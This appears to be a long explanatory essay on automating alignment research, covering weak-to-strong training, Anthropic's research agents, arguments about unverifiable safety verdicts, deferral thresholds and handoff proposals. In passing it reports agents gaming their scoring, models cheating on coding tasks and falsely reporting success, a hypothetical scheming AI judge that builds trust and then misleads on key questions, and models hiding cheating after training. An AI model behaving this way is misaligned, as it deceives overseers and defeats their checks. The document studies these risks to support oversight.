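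A model can't have read whether project B will beat project A, but it may have picked up a sense of what tends to work from thousands of papers. It is unclear whether training on weak labels could get the model to use that sense. The GPT-4.1 system that learned to pick the better of two research ideas trained on correct labels, and on the harder pairs human panels chose no better than chance. A student can't learn which ideas are good from labels like the panels', and the theories of Lang and colleagues and of Yao and colleagues both assume a teacher that beats chance.

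Developers could leave out the human labels and have the model search for a set of answers that fit together well according to the model itself. But the model may settle on the wrong idea. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, but the model wasn't told this. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

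Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found a more worrying version of this problem. They tested several methods that use no labels, or only labels for easier questions, on political claims. Asked which claims were true, most of the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident on questions of political value, which have no factual answer, as on maths problems. A method that confused good research with fashionable research could fail in the same way, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may stay silent where nobody has the right answers. (They did not test weak-to-strong training itself.)

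### Nine AI agents take on the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving the whole research problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a small teacher model, a student model with eight times as many parameters, and the goal of raising PGR. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, which is similar to the reward modelling task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered little of the performance gap. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

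Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they worked 800 hours in total and were free to invent new methods. They could also check their score on the test questions as often as they liked and use it to guide their search, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

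Results on new kinds of data are more informative. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the guesses the student made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, gave a gain of half a point, well within the noise. Anthropic's summary says that this trial used the most effective method, but the full report describes a different method, with a PGR of 0.78. That method corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the student's own initial leanings, and the leanings of Sonnet 4's base model were too weak to correct much. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they could have drawn out stronger leanings by prompting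 the model differently. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. This seems plausible when each training run takes less than two hours and returns a score. The agents could try so many ideas that they needed little judgment about which would work. A team that can run only one year-long project has to choose before it sees any results.

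The agents made much more progress when they were each given a different, deliberately vague direction to start from, such as reweighting the data. When they all chose for themselves, they made less progress because they soon converged on similar ideas.

### Ten alignment failures

The August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), moved from a stand-in problem to alignment itself. Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and power seeking. For each failure, five agents devised ways to train a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The score measured how far a method moved the model from its starting point towards a perfect result on three to five benchmarks.

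According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of that gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases, they also reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor.

The methods may have weakened the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly did so, but their check could miss drops of around ten points. A longer version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten scores fell.

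Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't change how well they did.

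Agents gamed the scoring in both the April and August studies, though the researchers disqualified the attempts they caught.

In a further test, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the two models are close in ability (156 and 158 on a general capability index). Sonnet 5 was also working directly to raise the audit score used to judge the result, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.

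All of this depended on quick, agreed measures of success. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. In those cases agents could try far fewer ideas, so Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast which ideas will work before anyone runs them. Research would then depend on judgment again, and people would have to decide whether to trust the model's forecasts.

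### "Alien science"

Anthropic worries that AI systems that do research could eventually produce what it calls an "alien science", in which ideas are very hard for people to verify or contain errors that people struggle to notice. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect this to happen if developers reward these systems only for results.

For now, they say, people can understand the agents' ideas, and in far less time than it takes to come up with them. One method, for instance, first trains the student on the labels the teacher is most sure of, then on all of them. Even a method they call alien can be explained in a few sentences. It keeps only the half of the training examples where the teacher's labels best match how the student already groups similar cases, with some preference for examples on which the teacher is moderately unsure.

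Before training, each agent in the August study had to write a short paper explaining its method, and another AI checked the paper against the code. The agent could not change the paper after seeing the result, so it couldn't invent a justification to fit. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also suggest training for legibility, which is the aim of prover-verifier games.

A method that humans don't understand is less of a problem when its results can be scored reliably. If a strange training method repeatedly produces student models that are accurate on new data, a developer can use it without understanding it, as with a computer-checked proof. There is no such score for a strange argument in favor of funding project B.

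### Where PGR runs out

Both the ceiling and the student's score depend on correct answers. Burns and colleagues had those answers and kept them from the student. They note that nobody will have them for tasks that AI can do and people can't evaluate. A high PGR therefore shows that a weak teacher can draw good judgment out of a model on questions people can already mark, but not that a particular verdict is right when nobody knows the answer.

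A student with a PGR of 0.97 can also be right much less than 97% of the time. If the team judges 60% of past pairs correctly and a system trained on correct answers would judge 77% correctly, a student with a PGR of 0.97 would judge about 76.5% correctly. It would still be wrong on nearly one pair in four, and its PGR wouldn't show whether A and B were one of those pairs.

Without correct answers, the team may not even be able to tell whether training helped. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear students, a simple kind that is easy to analyse. In one of their examples, the correct answer depends on factors u and v, and a third factor, z, is a distraction. Each factor is +1 or −1 at random. The teacher's estimate is 2u + z + v. The student can't represent v, so it learns 2u + z. Here is how both would do in two possible worlds:

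| Correct answer | Teacher's average squared error | Student's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training makes things worse in the first world and better in the second, even though the teacher's labels and the student's predictions are the same in both. More unlabelled examples wouldn't help distinguish them.

Correct answers would help, and Li and Cai show that it may not take many. The number needed to choose among several teachers depends on how much the unlabelled data leaves undecided, not on how complex the student is. Their result is for linear students, so it is only a rough guide for large language models.

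Anthropic hopes eventually to use weak-to-strong methods to train AI in fuzzier skills, such as scoping research projects. Developers would have to work out the methods on tasks with known answers and trust that they also work on fuzzier tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can directly test whether they do. The team could at least test its trained system on pairs of past projects with known results. It would probably learn more about the system from even a few dozen such pairs than from another thousand of its members' opinions.

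## Why is alignment research a hard place to earn this trust?

Testing the team's system on a few dozen past projects would show how often it picks the winner when the winner is already known. But much alignment research is about whether a powerful AI system will behave well once people depend on it, and nobody has a list of right answers to that question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that a leading plan for making very capable AI safe could fail for this reason.

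In that plan, each generation of AI agents helps people study the next one. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new agent is to be scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research, the assessment could look convincing and be catastrophically wrong.

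### No safe way to learn from a mistake

Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. People can judge some other tasks well without clear criteria, as when they recognize a bus in a photograph but can't say exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One is deciding how much an honesty test, or an experiment on a small model, reveals about a more powerful model. Another is combining many such results into a single estimate. They also mention steering a body of research, as the team does when it chooses between projects A and B.

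Scientists have often misjudged such things. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics could afford the mistake, because believing in the aether didn't hurt anyone while the experiments caught up. An overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. (An overpessimistic one teaches little either, since the developer never deploys the system and never learns that it was safe.)

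People make errors in alignment research too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors by AI agents may be harder to spot:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so tip off the model it is testing.
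- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to be wrong about the same things.
- Agents can produce far more research, which gives reviewers more hidden connections to look for and less time to find them.
- Agents may use arguments that people can't follow at all.

Of these, the first has the best support, because training on human approval has already made models more convincing without making them much more accurate. The third has some support, since more capable models make more similar mistakes. As for the last, people could still follow even the strangest method Anthropic's research agents came up with.

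Today's models also fail in cruder ways. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as people give agents work that is harder to verify.

### Training on a task that people can mark

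If people can't reliably judge the work that matters, developers could train an agent on a similar task that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone could tell whether it did. In their example, developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. The developers train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those results are known.

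Suppose the existing test asks 1,000 factual questions and counts the false answers. A model that tells the truth about geography but lies about its own mistakes would do well. An agent trained to predict scores would correctly forecast this without having learned anything about the lies, so the substitute task is only as good as the tests it uses. Checking whether the agent can also design a better experiment would require someone who can recognise one, and the developers chose the substitute because they couldn't count on having such a person.

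The same doubt applies to a system trained on pairs of research ideas that experiments have already compared. The experiments show which idea did better on a benchmark, but nobody can check judgments about how closely benchmark results correspond to safety, either.

Breaking the task into smaller questions, as in debate, may not solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of those questions still need judgment, and that existing methods have no good way to combine answers that are probabilities and that may all be wrong for the same reason.

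### Ten studies with one flaw

Suppose AI agents carry out ten studies of a new model, and each would miss a deceptive model half the time. All ten find nothing wrong. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a deceptive model is:

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, for example that deception always leaves a certain trace in a model's internal activity. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case the studies are useless and will all miss. The chance becomes:

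0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 10.1%

This is about 100 times higher, although nobody made a mistake in any individual study. If the team initially saw a 20% chance that the model was deceptive, and an honest model would always pass, the first calculation lowers that chance to about 1 in 4,100. The second lowers it only to about 1 in 41.

More studies of the same kind hardly help:

| Number of studies | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with a 10% risk of a shared flaw |
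|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 21% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10.0% |

After the fifth study, the team would do much better to test the assumption than to run more studies. If the team could cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 5%, the chance that all ten studies miss would fall to about 5%. More studies alone could not lower it that far.

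The shared flaw would also be hard to see in the studies' past results, because the correlation between any two studies' misses is only about 0.09. The formula for grouped verdicts, used earlier for track records, would count the ten studies as about 5.5 independent ones and give about a 4% chance that they all miss, less than half the true figure. The estimate is too low because the formula is suited to errors that always overlap a little, while this flaw usually has no effect but occasionally makes all the studies miss.

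Something like this happened in finance before 2008. Analysts priced bundles of mortgages using estimates of how often borrowers would default together, which they took from years when house prices had only risen. When prices fell, the estimates all proved wrong at once. Checking the calculations more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the flaw was in the choice of years.

Critics of the argument reply that people will know some AI-generated research is bad, even if they can't tell which, and will give all of it less weight. They think the likely result is wasted research rather than false confidence, and that a million papers would move opinion only as much as a few thousand good ones.

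People probably will react that way, but it matters how they apply the discount. Suppose the team distrusts the studies and assumes that each would miss a deceptive model 80% of the time, not 50%. With ten studies, the team would estimate the chance that all miss at about 11%, which is close to the true figure. With 100 studies, it would estimate one in five billion, while the true figure is still at least 10%. When agents can produce studies by the hundred, the team has to discount the body of work as a whole, and to do that it needs some idea of what the studies have in common.

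The team could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, leaving fewer connections to trace. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the team would then be relying on the agent's judgment about which papers those are.

### The research that people can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), partly because the essay is about a nearer goal, getting AI systems to safely do alignment research at the level of the best human experts. People wouldn't need to evaluate a superintelligence's work to reach that goal.

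Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only need to check whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they also have to interpret results, but experiments and formal proof constrain their interpretations, and people have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad. What Carlsmith calls conceptual research has neither kind of check. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and they see the answer too late or never. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are examples, and experts in those fields continue to disagree.

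Much alignment research is ordinary science by this standard. One of Carlsmith's examples is a study which found that training a model not to express bad intentions in its chain of thought hid its cheating without stopping it. Such experiments run at computer speed, and other researchers can repeat them. Anthropic's agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour that had benchmarks, which fits this optimistic view.

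Carlsmith counts research as conceptual if no test can help by the time people have to evaluate it. The recommendation to fund project B is therefore conceptual, and so harder to check, even though projects A and B are both experimental. The team has to judge it on Friday, and project B's results won't be open to ordinary scientific checks for a year.

Carlsmith accepts that conceptual work matters, and that any safety assessment is partly conceptual because somebody has to combine the evidence. He hopes automated experiments can improve the tools for evaluating conceptual work. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those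 people notice them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade, as evidence of how it would do on problems that nobody can grade.

This partly answers the doubt about substitute tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments. Some doubt will remain because the step from the hardest problems people can mark to the ones they can't is always a guess. That guess could be much better if researchers had watched hundreds of models take similar steps and knew when they tended to fail.

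Carlsmith's division depends on whether an idea can be tested, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. This answers the objection that ordinary science relies on conceptual thinking too. Suppose one experiment finds that nerve cells reabsorb a signalling chemical in about 1 millisecond, another finds that it takes about 10, and both results hold up when other laboratories repeat the experiments. To explain the difference, someone has to realise that the first experiment measured how fast the chemical leaves the gap between the cells, not how fast the cells reabsorb it. Once somebody has suggested that explanation, a laboratory can test it.

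The critics have a good answer to this. If the team asks an AI system whether a paper overlooks anything important, the team can investigate any omission the system names, but has nothing to investigate if the system says nothing is missing. A finding that a model shows no sign of scheming has the same problem.

Developers who automate research that makes AI more capable face similar problems, so they have a commercial reason to look for solutions. But Carlsmith points out that they can retry a failed training run, but might not get a second chance after a flawed safety assessment. This quite possibly makes alignment research harder to automate, however much effort goes into it.

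### Can people delegate work they cannot judge?

An older objection concerns the people who delegate the research. Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert tries to explain why this is impossible, but the client treats the explanation as a detail to sort out later. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to AI to be in the client's position. A more capable expert wouldn't help, because the client doesn't know what to ask for and can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud.

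In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. A colleague examines the model's internal activity, finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question, and reports no deception. Their boss then trusts the answer. The report is correct, but the answer has nothing to do with the plan. Wentworth argues that trial and error can't fix this problem because the boss doesn't know anything has gone wrong.

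One reply is that people often delegate work they couldn't do themselves, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. A review published with Wentworth's essay adds that if checking weren't easier, even someone who had solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone. The reviewer still thinks delegation would work only if people moved slowly and had strong protections against deception, which they don't yet know how to build.

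The Jacobian counterexample was much easier to check than to find, but a choice between research proposals doesn't seem much easier to check than to make, and experienced safety researchers often disagree on such choices. The objection is therefore stronger against letting AI choose projects than against letting it run experiments.

A track record can make up for some ignorance, but someone has to judge the past work, and in alignment research that takes expertise. Wentworth advises acquiring that expertise, and the essay argues that even partial understanding helps, because someone who knows more ways a plan can fail is more likely to notice one.

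### A judge with aims of its own

Bowkis and colleagues assume in their argument that agents don't scheme, and Wentworth's client can go wrong even with an honest expert. A system with its own aims adds a different problem, because it could be accurate where people check its verdicts and misleading where they don't.

Suppose the team tests its system on 300 past pairs of projects, and the system picks the better project 77% of the time. That record is strong evidence of skill but very weak evidence of motive. Like the dishonest adviser in the chess trial, a system that aimed to discourage research on deception detectors could first build trust by giving good verdicts. If it would pass the test as often as an honest system, then by Bayes' rule a team that thought there was a 5% chance of such an aim before the test should still think so after a pass.

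The system also wouldn't have to mislead the team often. If it answered 98 questions out of 100 honestly and gave false answers to the two that affected its goals, its accuracy would fall by at most two percentage points, which the team probably wouldn't notice. Ordinary incompetence is easier to tolerate because its errors aren't concentrated in the most important decisions.

Checking verdicts at random helps if the system can't tell which ones the team will check, because any inaccurate verdict might then be exposed. But the team can only check verdicts whose correctness it can eventually establish. For example, it won't deploy a model that the system calls dangerous just to test that verdict.

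Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it, and people usually rely on both. A manager who reviews an employee's code will catch most honest mistakes but may miss a bug that the employee has carefully hidden. The review is enough if the manager has separate reasons to think the employee isn't hiding bugs. For an AI system, those reasons would have to come from its training, its behavior across many situations, and what researchers can find in its internal activity. Carlsmith notes that a scheming system could also interfere with some of this evidence, or withhold good research it could do.

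The same pattern can arise without any scheming. If developers reward a system for correct answers where they know the answers, and for approval where they don't, it may learn to be accurate on the first kind of question and agreeable on the second. Its record on the first kind would look excellent. A good track record also wouldn't settle whether current systems have hidden aims, though Carlsmith thinks such aims might not arise in the systems people want to use for this work.

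### A safety verdict and its reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models as "low". The previous report rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the new 186-page report. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if the models were misaligned.

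Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

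So METR accepted the conclusion while giving little weight to much of the argument for it. This matters because how long the conclusion holds depends on why the models were safe. If their training made them safe, a more capable model trained in the same way might be safe too, but each new model weakens the case if they were safe only because they couldn't do much harm unnoticed. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

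The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but made no cuts. An earlier METR review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) raised a problem similar to that of the misaligned judge. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was that a model may recognise when people are testing it, which would weaken the results of alignment tests.

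In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had much more access for this work than most readers have. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's account of much of the evidence behind its conclusions. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might have remained unsure even after reading it.

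## How should an overseer decide whether to defer?

The team has until Friday to choose between projects A and B, and by then it won't have a full explanation of the verdict or a perfect record to judge it by. The team can still estimate the probability that the verdict is right, and how high that probability would have to be for funding B to make sense.

### When the team and the system disagree

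Take the earlier example of a system that picks the better project in 70% of pairs, but suppose that the team's figure is 55%, not 60%. If their errors are independent, they disagree in two kinds of case:

- The system is right and the team is wrong in 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.315 of pairs.
- The team is right and the system is wrong in 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 of pairs.

The system and the team disagree on 48% of pairs, and the system is right in about 66% of those (0.315 / 0.48). This is a little below 70% because the team's preference for A is weak evidence against B.

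In practice the errors will probably overlap, since the team and the system have learned from many of the same papers. The table keeps their accuracy at 70% and 55% and changes only how often both are wrong:

| Pairs that both get wrong | Pairs they disagree on | System right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% (independent errors) | 48% | 66% | 74% |
| 20% | 35% | 71% | 69% |
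| 25% | 25% | 80% | 67% |

Overlapping errors strengthen the case for deferring in a disagreement. A team that shares most of the system's mistakes will seldom catch one, so when it objects, the team is usually wrong. Agreement, however, becomes less reassuring. In every row, the share of pairs that only the system gets right exceeds the share that only the team gets right by 15 points, the difference between the system's 70% accuracy and the team's 55%. The more accurate judge is therefore right in most disagreements, whatever the overlap.

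The team may also know something that the system doesn't. If B's only engineer had resigned, that would settle the matter, but most facts are weaker evidence. Before the team considers any new fact, the odds that B is better are 0.315 to 0.165, or about 1.9 to 1. To reverse the decision, a fact has to be more than 1.9 times as likely to turn up if A is better as it is if B is better.

Suppose a colleague elsewhere mentions an unpublished experiment in which a goal shift vanished after further training. If the team would expect to hear such a report 60% of the time when A is better and 20% of the time when B is better, the probability that B is better falls from 66% to 39%, and the team should keep A. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the probability is still 56%. This calculation works only if neither the team nor the system already knew about the experiment. If the team preferred A because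 of the experiment, the 66% already accounts for it.

### Learning to defer

Machine learning researchers have studied the reverse choice, in which an AI system decides whether to pass a case to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier to make predictions and a "rejector" to decide whether the classifier or a human expert should handle each case. If all errors are equally bad, the ideal rejector sends each case to whichever is more likely to be right.

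Suppose the team's record of 100 pairs looks like this:

| Subject | Pairs | Team right | System right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty tests | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Everything else | 80 | 40 | 58 |

Always following the system gives 70 correct choices, and always following the team gives 55. Letting the team decide about honesty tests and the system decide the rest gives 73. Training the classifier and rejector together may do better still, because training can then focus the classifier on cases where the expert is weak.

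A rejector can learn when to defer to an expert without learning how the expert thinks. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) considers experts who have context that the model lacks. The model can't reproduce their predictions, but it can still learn from a case's visible features whether an expert is likely to be right. With the roles reversed, the team should also be able to learn where an illegible system tends to be right without learning why.

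*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) showed that earlier methods could fail to find a good division of cases even where a perfect one existed. The right division can also change if people's reliability changes, as a research team's might. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that most work on deferral assumes this reliability is fixed, although fatigue and bias make it vary. Its rejector, the component that decides when to defer, therefore uses the expert's recent results.

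Research teams have much less data than these methods usually need. A lead of three in 20 pairs could easily be luck, so the team might do better to use the overall 66% than to decide about honesty tests itself. The team should also write the rejector's rule itself. If the AI system chose which cases people would see and had aims of its own, it could keep the cases that mattered to it.

### How sure is sure enough?

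So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose that acting on a verdict brings a gain *g* if the verdict is right and a loss *L* if it is wrong, both measured against what the team would otherwise do. If the verdict has probability *p* of being right, acting on it is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive when:

p > L / (L + g)

The threshold varies a great deal between decisions:

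| Decision | Loss compared with gain | The verdict's chance of being right must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Spend a month of computing on something that could save two | L = g/2 | 33% |
| Choose between two new projects of similar cost and promise | L = g | 50% |
| Drop a project that is well under way for a new one | L = 3g | 75% |
| Deploy a model that the system calls safe | L = 99g | 99% |

A 66% chance is enough for the first two decisions. If A and B are both new and cost about the same, the team should fund B, even though it will be wrong about one time in three. A good chance of saving two months of computing justifies the risk of wasting one.

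For "safe to deploy", however, even 299 correct verdicts in a row would show only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below 1%. The 99-to-1 ratio of loss to gain is also a guess. If the loss were 9,999 times the gain, the threshold would be 99.99%, and the team would need about 30,000 correct verdicts in a row. Nobody will have such a record for safety verdicts, so the case for deployment has to rest largely on other evidence.

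Whether a safety verdict passes depends on how common dangerous models are, as well as on the system's accuracy. Suppose the system classifies 95% of safe models and 95% of dangerous ones correctly. If one model in ten is dangerous, a model it classifies as safe has a 99.4% chance of being safe. If three in ten are dangerous, the chance is 97.8%, which is too low to pass.

### Reversible mistakes and cheap tests

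Suppose the team has already started project A. Switching to B would gain the equivalent of four months' work if the verdict is right and lose twelve if it is wrong. Switching is worthwhile only if the chance that the verdict is right exceeds 12 / (12 + 4) = 75%. At 66%, the team would lose about a month and a half of work on average by switching.

Now suppose the team can review B after two months and go back to A if B looks bad. If the review catches three out of four bad choices, at a cost of two months each, and never stops a good one, the expected loss from a wrong verdict is:

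0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 12 = 4.5 months

The threshold drops to 4.5 / (4.5 + 4), or about 53%, so the team should switch. The verdict is no more reliable than before, but the team can undo most of the damage if the verdict is wrong.

A short test can have a similar effect. Suppose no review is possible, but a two-week pilot would give the right answer 80% of the time, whichever project is better. If B passes, its chance of being the better project rises from 66% to about 88%, well over 75%. Running the pilot and switching only if B passes gains about 0.8 months on average, after subtracting the two weeks it takes. The team should be willing to spend up to about 1.3 months on such a test. It shouldn't run the test if neither result would change its decision.

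These methods help less with deployment. A company can withdraw a model that gives bad medical advice, but only if somebody notices the problem while withdrawal is still possible. A limited release, as a kind of pilot, will reveal many ordinary faults, but it is much less useful for detecting a model that would behave well until it had more power.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

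A team that checks these thresholds every time still makes the decisions. If it comes to accept nearly every verdict, it will have gradually handed those decisions to the AI, perhaps without noticing. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes Daniel Kokotajlo's March 2026 distinction between handing over trust and handing over decisions. People hand over trust when AI systems could seriously harm them and they rely on the systems not to. They hand over decisions when the systems make the choices, even if a person still formally approves each one.

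Trusting an AI system is different from letting it make important decisions. A team that chooses its own projects but lets AI agents write all its code gives the agents a good deal of trust but few important decisions. A team that funds whatever an isolated system recommends hands over the decisions, but gives the system less power to do harm in other ways. To trust a system, a team needs evidence about its aims, and to hand over decisions, it also needs evidence that the system has good judgment and shares its priorities, because an honest, obedient adviser might still steer the research somewhere the team wouldn't want to go.

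Critics find the distinction unclear. They point out that a company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, but nobody would say that the shareholders had at some point "handed over trust". They would rather ask how much oversight remains and how many independent checks a system has to get past. Those questions are probably more practical for the team, since it is unlikely to reach a clear moment of handoff.

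A public dispute in November 2026 involved the same issue. Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said AI should oversee research. In 2024, Amodei had predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give people orders. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei replied that letting AI govern society is different from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug.

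Amodei also wants people to supervise AI that helps build the next generation of AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another with full autonomy, but hasn't said how much autonomy would be acceptable. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's stock market filing. Relying on Claude for that much code takes a lot of trust, though people may still be deciding what the code is for.

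### Three ways to hand over alignment research

Some safety researchers want to prepare for a point at which people can no longer usefully oversee AI research. One proposal describes three jobs that a developer could give an AI system at that point:

- **One-time handoff:** the system does all the remaining work of making superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) safe.
- **Iterated handoff:** the system builds and checks a somewhat more capable successor, which then does the same.
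- **AI adviser:** the system investigates whether people should trust it with one of the other two jobs, and advises them.

The proposal's test is whether a handoff would be safer than keeping people in charge, not whether it would be safe in absolute terms, since people also make mistakes, leak secrets and stop paying attention to alarms. The AI system therefore has to be more trustworthy than the people it replaces and more capable at everything the job requires.

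Capability is easier to test than trustworthiness. Researchers could work with the system for several months, and remove a year of safety research from its training data to see whether it rediscovers the results. To show that it is trustworthy, they would have to rule out that it is faking good behaviour, and explain why it would stay safe as the work became harder.

Iterated handoff is meant to make this decision manageable by taking small steps. A system that can be relied on for three months of research would help create one that can be relied on for six, so each test would resemble the job that follows it. People would read samples of an AI adviser's logs. They might ask whether it had considered a particular objection or run a particular experiment, then check the relevant logs.

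Critics ask how this could start, since training on people's approval won't produce good alignment arguments if people can't recognise them. Defenders reply that the first system only needs to do a few months of work faithfully, and that people can concentrate on detecting deception at each step. But if people do detect deception, training against the warning signs might only hide them, as in the study of cheating that Carlsmith cites. Defenders accept that this is difficult, and regard it as the main problem people still have to solve.

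### What the AI's aims and judgment would have to be like

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt and Stastny, February 2026) gives a more detailed account. It mainly covers full deference, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage other serious risks, and make the strategic decisions.

The essay's first requirement for the AI's aims is that it does not scheme. The AI must also accept correction and shutdown through an official channel, follow instructions, and leave people in control of long-term questions such as how to govern the world. It must try hard even on tasks where nobody can check the result. As a rough standard, the essay suggests that the outcome should be as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers had done the work.

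The AI also needs sound ways of forming and revising beliefs where feedback is poor or absent. Redwood Research wants it to be well calibrated, open-minded and free of motivated reasoning, and to stay that way through the equivalent of years of work. It also wants groups of agents to avoid talking each other into strange beliefs. The essay argues that an AI with the judgment of thoughtful safety researchers would probably be good enough, even though those researchers disagree strongly with one another. Poor choices might make the work several times slower, but experiments could settle many of the disagreements.

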